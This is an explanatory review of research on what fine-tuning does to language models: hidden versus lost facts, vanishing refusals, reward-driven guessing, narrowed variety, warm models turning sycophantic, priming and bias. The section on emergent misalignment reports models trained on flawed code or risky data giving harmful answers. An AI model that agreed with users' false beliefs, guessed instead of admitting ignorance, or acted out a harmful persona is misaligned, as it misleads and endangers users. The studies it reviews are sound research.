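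On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in a thousand attempts. A fact can therefore still be in the weights when the model repeatedly fails to produce it, and rewording the question might not be enough to recover it.

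Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a method that doesn't require access to a model's internals. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. Two test whether the model has stored the fact, by giving it the original article up to the point where the answer appears and asking it to continue the sentence or answer a question. Four test whether the model can recall the fact without that help, two of them in reverse. For example, if the direct question asks where Oasis played their first gig, the reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

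The model answers each question eight times and passes it if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model passes at least one of the two storage questions, and as known only if it passes all four recall questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this test, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly. Smaller models hadn't stored many of the facts, and also failed to recall some that they had stored. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model hadn't stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while more of the errors involved facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall.

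Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the two are defined. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would pass at least one of two storage questions 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. That would look like a large recall problem even though no question was harder than any other.

Other results are harder to explain in this way. Most of the models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but none did noticeably worse when they could choose it from a list. Reasoning before answering also helped models designed to reason answer correctly on 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but on only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

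Both teams' work shows that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a fact is missing, and it provides questions that could help test whether the fact is there. Neither team compared the same model before and after fine-tuning, so their work doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the failures.

### Freezing what two tasks share

Researchers can also study the damage by protecting part of the network and measuring how much less it forgets. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, did this with tasks that involved judging sentiment, translating, and answering questions about a passage. To find the components that matter for a task, they removed key information from the input, such as the word "tedious" from a film review. They then estimated how much the resulting change in each connection would affect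 the answer and kept the 400 connections with the largest effects.

Fine-tuning on one task generally made the models worse at the others. The loss tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more of the connections important to them. This was only a correlation, so the researchers froze the shared components and fine-tuned the rest of the network. Across nine combinations of model and tasks, using Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, scores on the other task were always higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%.

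These percentages are relative to the reduced score, so they can make the benefit look larger than it is. If ordinary fine-tuning cut a score from 50 to 10, an 84% improvement would raise it only to about 18. The researchers also report no comparison with freezing the same number of randomly chosen components. Freezing any part of a network limits how much it can change, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to sharing.

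The experiment suggests that changes to shared components cause some of the damage, but it doesn't show whether that damage erases knowledge. The researchers froze the components before the harm occurred, which prevented a loss rather than reversing one. Their question-answering task also supplied the passage containing the answer, so it tested reading comprehension more than recall.

### A test for one lost fact

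Someone who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can combine these methods. For example, the publisher's model that was trained on cookery books no longer names Jørn Utzon as the architect of the Sydney Opera House. The first step is to read its answers in full, in case they name Utzon in a form that the scoring software missed. If they don't, the next step is to ask about the fact in several ways, eight times each, and count the correct answers.

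The table gives invented results for the original model and for two possible versions of the cookery model, A and B:

| Check | Original | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?" | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "Name the architect of Sydney's opera house." | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| The first question, after three solved examples on other subjects | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| "The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973. Its architect was" | 8 | 7 | 0 |
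| "What is Jørn Utzon best known for designing?" | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| The first question, with four architects to choose from | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| The first question, with reasoning before the answer | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| The first question, after retraining on other facts | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The original model's column confirms that it knew the fact and that the questions work. Version A still has the fact. It fails when someone asks directly, but it names Utzon when the prompt contains solved examples or an unfinished sentence, and neither contains his name. Version B gives no sign of having the fact. Its two correct choices out of eight are what guessing among four options would produce. (The options should change order each time, so that the model can't score well by always choosing the same letter.)

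The last check is to repeat Zheng's test on a smaller scale by retraining a copy of each model on a few hundred questions that the original model could answer, none of them about Utzon or the building. The retrained copies should also be tested on some questions that the original model got wrong in every format. If retraining seems to restore those answers too, the questions are too easy to guess.

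Version B has probably lost the fact, but *Inside-Out* shows why these checks can't prove it. If B's internal activity is accessible, a probe could test whether B still ranks Utzon above other architects. A practical alternative is to teach B the fact again, along with a comparable fact that the original model never learned. If B learns Utzon's name much faster than the new fact, some trace of the name probably remained.

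One question can't show what happened to the rest of the model's knowledge, so the same checks should cover a random sample of perhaps 100 lost answers. The questions needn't cost much, since Calderon and colleagues estimate about $500 to test a leading commercial model on all 2,150 of their facts, or roughly $23 per hundred. If 70 of the 100 answers come back under at least one check, and hardly any answers to the comparison questions do, most of the measured forgetting is a problem of access. The model may need to relearn the other 30.

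## How does fine-tuning distort answers when the knowledge is still there?

A fine-tuned model can keep a fact and retrieve it easily but still answer badly. Such response distortions include presenting a guess as a certainty, giving every user the same suggestion, and agreeing with a mistake the model could have corrected.

Developers want some changes of this kind. A bank that trains a model on one-sentence replies wants shorter answers, and the maker of a companion app wants friendlier ones. A change becomes a distortion when it goes beyond what the developer wanted, for instance if the friendlier model also tells users that their false beliefs are true. Whether a drop in refusals is an improvement or a fault can therefore depend on the product.

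### Refusals that disappear

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to answer 3,189 (15%) of the 21,036 factual questions used in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, typically replying that it couldn't find or verify the information. The researchers then used LoRA to train it on facts that were new to it. After training on one such fact, it refused 758 questions, and after training on ten, it refused none. This is probably because every training example paired a question with an answer, so none of them showed a refusal.

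Answering more often had some benefits. The model trained on ten facts consistently answered 111 questions correctly that the original model had never got right. The original had refused to answer about a fifth of these, and it probably contained the knowledge needed for some of them.

But the same training made the model rely more on a few answers. The original model's most frequent answer, "Animalia", came up 661 times. After training on ten facts, the most frequent was Alençon, a town in France, which came up 9,393 times. The number of different answers fell from 48,136 to 22,804. Training on 100 new facts and 1,000 that the model already knew prevented this narrowing. The model then gave 59,914 different answers, more than the original, but it still never refused to answer.

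The experiment can't fully separate distortion from lost knowledge. After training on the ten facts, the model failed on 409 questions that the original had always answered correctly. In 29% of these cases it gave one of its overused answers, which may have displaced a fact that was still in the weights. The researchers tried ten prompts per question but didn't check whether brief retraining on other facts would restore the answers. They also made ten passes through the data at a fairly high learning rate, and fewer passes or a lower rate might have done less harm.

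### When a wrong guess costs nothing

Reinforcement learning can discourage refusals through its scoring. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned one point. A wrong answer earned nothing, and neither did "I don't know". If the model has a probability $p$ of guessing correctly, its expected rewards are

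$$\text{guess: } p\times 1 + (1-p)\times 0 = p \qquad\qquad \text{refuse: } 0$$

Guessing therefore raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is one in a thousand. If the model lost a point for a wrong answer, guessing would help only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

After this training, the models rarely refused to answer, even when a question had no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. Across the four models and three sets of unanswerable questions, the refusal rate after training was below 10% in all but one case. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and there isn't enough information to work out which one. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

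Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded models for refusing them. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics was 85%, compared with 90% after the standard training. The instruction-tuned models often learned to refuse within 50 training steps, which suggests that they could already recognise many of the faulty problems but had not been rewarded for pointing them out.

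The new habit carried over to factual questions with no answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of these, compared with 9% after standard training. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. However, all their answerable test questions were about mathematics, so the result doesn't show whether the model could tell which factual questions had answers.

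The scoring counted a refusal only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know." A model that instead explained what was missing from the problem got no credit, so the refusal rates may understate how often the models noticed a fault.

### Confidence

Fine-tuning can also make a model more certain without making it more accurate, which worsens its calibration even if it hasn't lost any facts. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The pre-trained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but the match became much worse after post-training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes loss of calibration as a general risk of the method. It also notes that the method shifts probability towards answers that were already likely. This shift can reduce variety as well as calibration.

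### Why preference training narrows the choice

Preference training usually rewards the model for answers that people like and penalises it for moving too far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the probabilities that strike the best balance between the two:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(a)}{\tau}\right)$$

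Here $\pi_0(a)$ is the original probability of answer $a$, $V(a)$ is its reward, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model asked for a metaphor about time compares it to a river with probability 0.5, a thief with probability 0.3 and a weaver with probability 0.2. If people like all three equally, the rewards cancel out and the probabilities stay the same. But people tend to prefer familiar answers. According to work cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators favour answers to which a pre-trained model assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

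One simple way to represent that taste is to set the reward to $V(a) = \alpha \ln \pi_0(a)$, where $\alpha$ is how strongly people favour typical answers. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)^{\,1+\alpha/\tau}$$

If $\alpha/\tau$ is 2, training cubes the original probabilities and rescales them. The river's probability rises to 78%, while the thief's falls to 17% and the weaver's to 5%. If $\alpha/\tau$ is 9, the river reaches 99.4% and the weaver appears about once in 10,000 answers. More ratings wouldn't solve this, because a more accurate reward model would only match the annotators' taste more closely.

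In this formula, an answer's probability never falls to exactly zero if it starts above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse onto a single answer, but a user could still need 10,000 attempts to get the weaver. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. The pressure towards collapse comes from maximising average reward, which a model can do by always giving the highest-scoring answer.

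### Where the variety goes

Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback helped models handle new kinds of input better than supervised fine-tuning did, but made their answers less varied. Later work suggests that supervised fine-tuning can also reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models that went through the same three training stages. The models trained to reason lost variety on every kind of task during supervised fine-tuning, leaving little for preference training to remove. The models trained to follow instructions kept some variety after supervised fine-tuning, until preference training sharply reduced it.

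Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's answers if the training examples are alike, for instance because one or two related models wrote them all. But it doesn't always have this effect. In the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, models were either less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and the dataset.

A fine-tuned model may still contain the alternatives it no longer gives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on choices in which every option should be equally likely. The models could describe the correct distribution, but when asked to pick, they gave the same option more than 94% of the time. The study traces this failure to post-training that teaches models to follow instructions.

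In some cases, the favourite's score was more than 14 higher than another option's, which makes it over a million times as probable. Users can increase randomness by raising a setting called temperature, which divides every score by the same number. Even a temperature of 2 would leave the favourite about 1,100 times as probable. It would work much better to ask the model to write out the probabilities and then use an ordinary random-number generator to choose.

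### How alike are the models in use?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 leading open and commercial models 100 requests with many good answers, 50 times each. They converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared them by cosine similarity. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

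Any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, which raises their similarity score. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains after this comparison, but much less than the raw similarities suggest.

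Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 commercial models, and 80.5% of the metaphors mentioned a river. That share is high, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team had a reliable sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

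Changing the prompt made the answers more varied. Across 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the classifiable answers. That fell to about 35% when the prompt asked the model either to write as a poet known for startling imagery or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and more answers became hard to classify, so some of the added variety may be only in wording. Still, if a model can produce an unusual metaphor when asked, it hasn't lost that ability.

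Neither study compared models before and after fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the repetition comes from pre-training data, later training or something else, so their figures measure how uniform the models are but not how much of that uniformity fine-tuning caused.

### Warm models and wrong answers

The effects of training on tone are clearer, because Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, compared five fine-tuned models with their original versions. Four were open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing their content or factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies, making two passes through the data.

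The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points. The gap between warm and original models changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question:

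| User's message | Extra errors from warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down asks if the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees. The developer of such a model presumably wanted only the sympathy.

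Most of the models had not lost general ability. Four of the five scored about as well as before on MMLU, and they also did about as well on school mathematics and on refusing harmful requests. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so forgetting may account for some of its errors. Warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.

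Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The resulting models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore didn't cause the damage by itself, although the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in more than warmth.

The strongest evidence for distortion comes from models that the researchers didn't fine-tune. When they instructed three original models to be warm, accuracy sometimes fell as well, by up to 14 points for Qwen when the user expressed a wrong belief. An instruction doesn't change the weights, so it can't erase a fact. However, the losses were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned models may also have forgotten some facts. How much they forgot, if anything, is unclear because the study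 reports error rates and doesn't test whether the warm models could still recover each lost answer.

The reason warmth has this effect is uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, and that a model may learn to associate warmth with softening the truth from human writing. If so, training examples in which a kind speaker corrects a mistake might help to separate the two.

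### When one new text colours other answers

Training on a single text can also distort a model's answers. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text contained one of 12 key words for a colour, a place, a job or a food. One strange text about hurricanes associated joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

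They call this priming and measure it by how much more probable the key word becomes in other sentences on the same theme:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{key word}\mid\text{other sentence})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{key word}\mid\text{other sentence})}$$

If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of polluted water is" rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the ratio is 100, but the model will still almost always give another colour. A high score therefore shows that the new text has affected other answers, but not necessarily that it has made them wrong.

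Priming depended on how surprising the key word was in its text. The word tended to spread to other answers if the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and spread very little if the probability was higher. Three exposures to a text, 20 training steps apart, were enough for the pattern to appear. The effect was much weaker across themes, so the vermilion text changed answers about other colours far more than answers about countries or jobs.

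To test whether surprise was the cause, Sun and colleagues rewrote the texts that spread most so that they introduced each key word more gradually, making it less surprising. The typical priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in a Gemma model and a Llama model, though the models still learned the original texts.

This fits Ren's account of a training step, in which a larger gap between the model's prediction and the training text produces a larger change elsewhere. But it isn't a complete explanation. Priming grew with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama. Sun and colleagues say they still don't understand the mechanism.

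The polluted-water answer is clearly a distortion, because it still includes muddy brown alongside vermilion. In other cases, the new word replaced an answer the model had previously given with high confidence. The priming score tracks only the key word, so it can't show whether the model could still give the old answer.

### Narrow lessons, broad changes in behaviour

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, making the model less likely to refuse harmful requests (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Emergent misalignment is a different problem, in which training on one narrow task leads to harmful behaviour on many unrelated tasks.

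Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and the models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

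The context may matter because the model infers from its training data what kind of person wrote them. Someone who competently writes unsafe code without warning the user may be malicious, and a model that imitates such a person would behave differently on other subjects too. By the same reasoning, a model trained on old texts might take on their outlook as well as their facts. Another possibility is that the weight updates that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour.

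*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests these explanations on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, the researchers identified a group of directions in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent a persona. Removing these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing them from the weight updates made almost no difference. Adding them to a model without the harmful training raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. These results favour the explanation that fine-tuning brought out a persona the model already had, at least in this one model.

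The problem also occurs in larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the rate in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from zero to 40.7%. The researchers then used a direction taken from the original model to push the trained model's internal activity towards honesty as it answered. The rate fell to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. Training had also lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the adjustment raised it to at least 74.6%. The researchers didn't retrain the model, so it must still have been able to give many of the honest answers it had stopped giving.

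Misalignment rates are hard to interpret because they depend on the questions and on how the answers are scored. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that some questions drew far more misaligned answers than others, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold can substantially change the rate for identical answers. A single rate also doesn't distinguish malice from a general loss of ability. For example, a model might recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine because it is acting out a harmful persona or because it has lost its knowledge of the safe dose.

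## Does fine-tuning make historical bias worse?

Fine-tuning can make historical bias worse, but it doesn't always. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own past decisions also teaches it the unfair ones, whereas general instruction tuning tends to make a model's answers kinder and more cautious. Researchers know much less about whether fine-tuning also worsens bias by making a model forget knowledge that contradicted a stereotype.

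*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) defines historical bias as a mismatch between the world as it is or was and the values that a model should reflect. It can arise even if the data are perfectly measured and sampled. In 2018, for instance, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that showed 5% women would have been accurate. More data can't settle whether that result would have been acceptable, because that is a question about values. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

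### A hiring record with no errors

Suppose an engineering firm fine-tunes a model to predict its hiring decisions, using 1,000 past applications from equally qualified people. The firm hired 400 of the 800 men and 50 of the 200 women, and every entry in the record is correct. The model's average loss is lowest, at 0.667, when its estimates match the record: 50% for a man and 25% for a woman. A fairer model that gave everyone the overall rate of 45% would have an average loss of 0.688, so training pushes the model away from the fairer answer.

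The firm then uses the model to pick the best 450 of 1,000 similar applicants. All 450 are men, because the model scores every man higher than every woman. Women made up 11% of the firm's previous hires.

Some obvious repairs don't work. More records from the same years would only make the estimates more precise. Duplicating women's records until there are as many as men's would leave the women's hiring rate at 25%. If the firm deletes the gender column, the model can still infer gender from clues such as a place on a women's hockey team. If the firm treats "hired" as meaning "suitable", it adds what Suresh and Guttag call measurement bias, which comes from using a poor stand-in for the quality the firm wants to measure.

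Bias in a model like this could have four origins. The model may have learned the stereotype that engineers are men during pre-training, or it may have learned it from the firm's record. Fine-tuning may have undone an earlier developer's correction of the stereotype. It may also have weakened the model's knowledge of successful women engineers, leaving less to contradict the stereotype.

### Inherited or newly learned?

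Some bias is present before any customer fine-tunes a model. *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models* (Anoop, Gangan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which GPT-3 was given a sentence about two Muslims walking into a building and continued it with accounts of armed attacks. The paper suggests that the model probably learned this from Islamophobia in its training text.

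Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, tried to separate inherited bias from newly learned bias in BERT, an older model with about 110 million parameters. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from some 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and compared how often it was right for women and for men in the same job. Adding noise to the pre-trained model's word representations, or skipping pre-training, made little difference to the gap between women and men.

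They also fitted an equation to the gap in each occupation $y$:

$$\log\frac{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{she}}}{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{he}}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B_y + \beta_2 \pi_y$$

TPR is the share of people in the occupation whom the model identifies correctly. $B_y$ is how strongly the model linked the occupation with "she" rather than "he" before fine-tuning, and $\pi_y$ is the share of women among that occupation's biographies in the fine-tuning data. The coefficient on $\pi_y$, $\beta_2$, was larger than the coefficient on $B_y$, $\beta_1$. The two are hard to compare, because $B_y$ is a difference in log-probabilities and $\pi_y$ is a proportion. But the experiments with altered models also suggest that the fine-tuning data matters more than the model's earlier bias, and Baksi and colleagues report that Steed and colleagues got mostly similar results on the same tasks in 2022.

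As in the hiring example, balancing the numbers of women and men in each occupation didn't help. Deleting the 75 words most closely associated with "he" and "she" did narrow the gap.

Inherited bias mattered more when Baksi and colleagues trained BERT to detect toxic comments. The model classed the single word "gay" as toxic. Removing every mention of such words from the fine-tuning data reduced the bias in a model without pre-training but not in BERT, probably because BERT had already learned how people use these words as insults online.

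In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied larger models and traced a different kind of bias mainly to pre-training. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. If the biases came mainly from the instruction data, models trained on the same dataset should have had similar biases.

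The biases were more alike in models that shared their pre-training than in models that shared their instruction data. The researchers measured how well each grouping fit with the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. It was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pre-training and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

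Even 0.104 is a low score, so pre-training only weakly explains the pattern. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, which could explain some of the difference between them. Fine-tuning still had large effects on individual biases. OLMo's score for one form of belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) rose from 0 to 0.53, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

The two teams' findings are compatible. A model learns about women and surgeons directly from biographies labelled with occupations, while general instructions contain little about how to compare survival rates. Only a few of the 32 biases, such as stereotyping, are social. A firm's hiring record resembles the biographies much more than it resembles general instructions, so a model trained on it will probably learn the firm's bias, whatever biases it had before.

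### When training exaggerates the data

The model in the hiring example reduced a small share of women to none. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar exaggeration with opinions. They took US survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently, and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 11 mixtures of the groups' answers, ranging from all one group's to all the other's.

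To measure the result, they counted how many of a model's answers matched each group's majority view:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

On questions the training covered, all three models amplified the imbalance in their data. If 70% of the training examples came from group 1 and the model's agreement with that group was 85%, for example, the amplification would be 15 points. The amplification persisted when the researchers used the full answer probabilities instead of the top answer, and when they added five times as many general questions to the training data. Models trained to reason before answering stayed much closer to the proportions in their training data.

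However, when Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the models' preferences usually reversed too. The models had apparently learned to favour certain option numbers as well as certain views, so the results may exaggerate how much their opinions changed.

### Corrections that wear off

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested whether a bias correction lasts through later fine-tuning. They applied three methods of reducing gender bias to seven older models of the same general type as BERT. One method retrains a model on text with the genders swapped, so that a doctor treats "her patient" instead of "his patient". All three methods reduced bias on tests that compare the probabilities a model assigns to different sentences.

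The researchers then fine-tuned the models to identify occupations, rate how similar two sentences are, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. The corrected models were generally less biased than the originals in rating similarity, but more biased in the other two tasks. In two models the researchers followed in detail, bias grew during fine-tuning with or without the earlier correction.

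The original models also became more biased, so at least some of the bias came from the new data rather than an old bias returning. All three sets of task data mentioned men more often than women. The set for judging whether one sentence follows from another contained 139,575 masculine words and 55,588 feminine ones. The sentence tests were also poor predictors of bias in the tasks, so the corrections may never have removed the associations that mattered in those tasks.

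Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They trained it to detect hate speech while discouraging it from relying on words such as "Muslim" and "black". They then fine-tuned it on more hate-speech data without this safeguard. To measure bias, they added up how far the rate of false alarms for each group differed from the overall rate:

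| Training | Difference in false alarms, template sentences | Difference in false alarms, dataset's own sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, no safeguard | 21.5 | 35.6 |
| Two stages, no safeguard | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| Two stages, safeguard in the first only | 10.0 | 34.3 |
| One stage, with the safeguard | 4.8 | 18.7 |

The correction still partly worked on the template sentences but had little effect on sentences from the dataset. In both cases, it worked best when it was part of the final training. Jin and colleagues also found that some corrections carried over to different tasks. Kaneko and colleagues object that the evidence on gender stereotypes came from one model and two datasets.

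These experiments added new classifiers, which chat assistants don't need, to models much smaller than current assistants. They therefore don't show how long a correction would last in a current model, but they suggest that a developer should test for bias after the last stage of training, on the task the model will perform.

### Kinder answers and older outlooks

Instruction tuning can also distort answers in the opposite direction from historical prejudice. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared real people's answers to social surveys with those of 18 open and commercial models asked to answer as particular kinds of people. The models tended to give kinder, safer and more socially approved answers than the respondents did. On a measure where 50% would match the human respondents, the models averaged 52.7% overall, 56.5%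 on questions about presenting oneself well and 56.9% on questions about avoiding harm.

To find the source of the lean, the researchers compared pre-trained Qwen2.5 models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning increased the lean at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and slightly decreased it at 3 billion. Three models also had trouble playing unpleasant people. Even when the prompt described someone antisocial and tolerant of harm, the models' answers on social approval, helping others and avoiding harm didn't fall below the human average. A researcher who used such models to simulate public opinion would underestimate how many people hold harsh views.

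A model that gives less prejudiced answers after fine-tuning may still be prejudiced. Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* that fine-tuning can hide flaws inherited from pre-training. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) cite an example from Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in which prejudice against African American English still affected models' judgements about employability and criminality after training had reduced their overt racism.

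Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers reflect the outlook of an earlier period. In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to give outdated names for birds behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century when asked about other subjects. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. This resembles the broad changes in behaviour that follow other kinds of narrow training.

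Old bird names contain no prejudice, so the model must have learned the rest of the period's outlook in pre-training. The telegraph answer isn't prejudiced either, but a model that adopts a period's outlook could also adopt its views on women or race. A museum that fine-tunes a model on Victorian catalogues should therefore test it on social questions, even if the catalogues contain nothing offensive.

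### When fine-tuning reduces bias

Fine-tuning can reduce bias when the training examples show the behaviour the developer wants. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, a 2025 study of supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model did better than the others on BBQ, a test of social bias. The correct response to some BBQ questions is "unknown" because they give too little information to answer. The model got 97% of these right, and 97% of the questions that did have an answer. When it named someone, it went against the stereotype 57% of the time.

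Liu and colleagues also removed political preferences that earlier fine-tuning had created. After a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture, the model again agreed equally with Democrats and Republicans, however one-sided it had been. Direct preference optimisation on a balanced mixture left most of the original preference in place.

A change in a bias score doesn't always mean that a stereotype has become weaker or stronger. For BBQ questions without an answer, Liu and colleagues use the score

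$$S = (1-\text{accuracy})\times\frac{n_s-n_a}{n_s+n_a}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_a$ count the answers that follow the stereotype and those that go against it. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 questions and follows the stereotype in eight of the other ten. Its score is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. If fine-tuning makes it name someone every time, and it still follows the stereotype in 80% of those answers, its score rises to 0.6. The stereotype is no stronger, but the model now acts on it ten times as often.

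This is a realistic risk, because training on as few as ten new facts has stopped a model from refusing factual questions. To show what changed, a developer needs to report the share of "unknown" answers separately from the share of the remaining answers that follow the stereotype.

### Does forgetting strengthen stereotypes?

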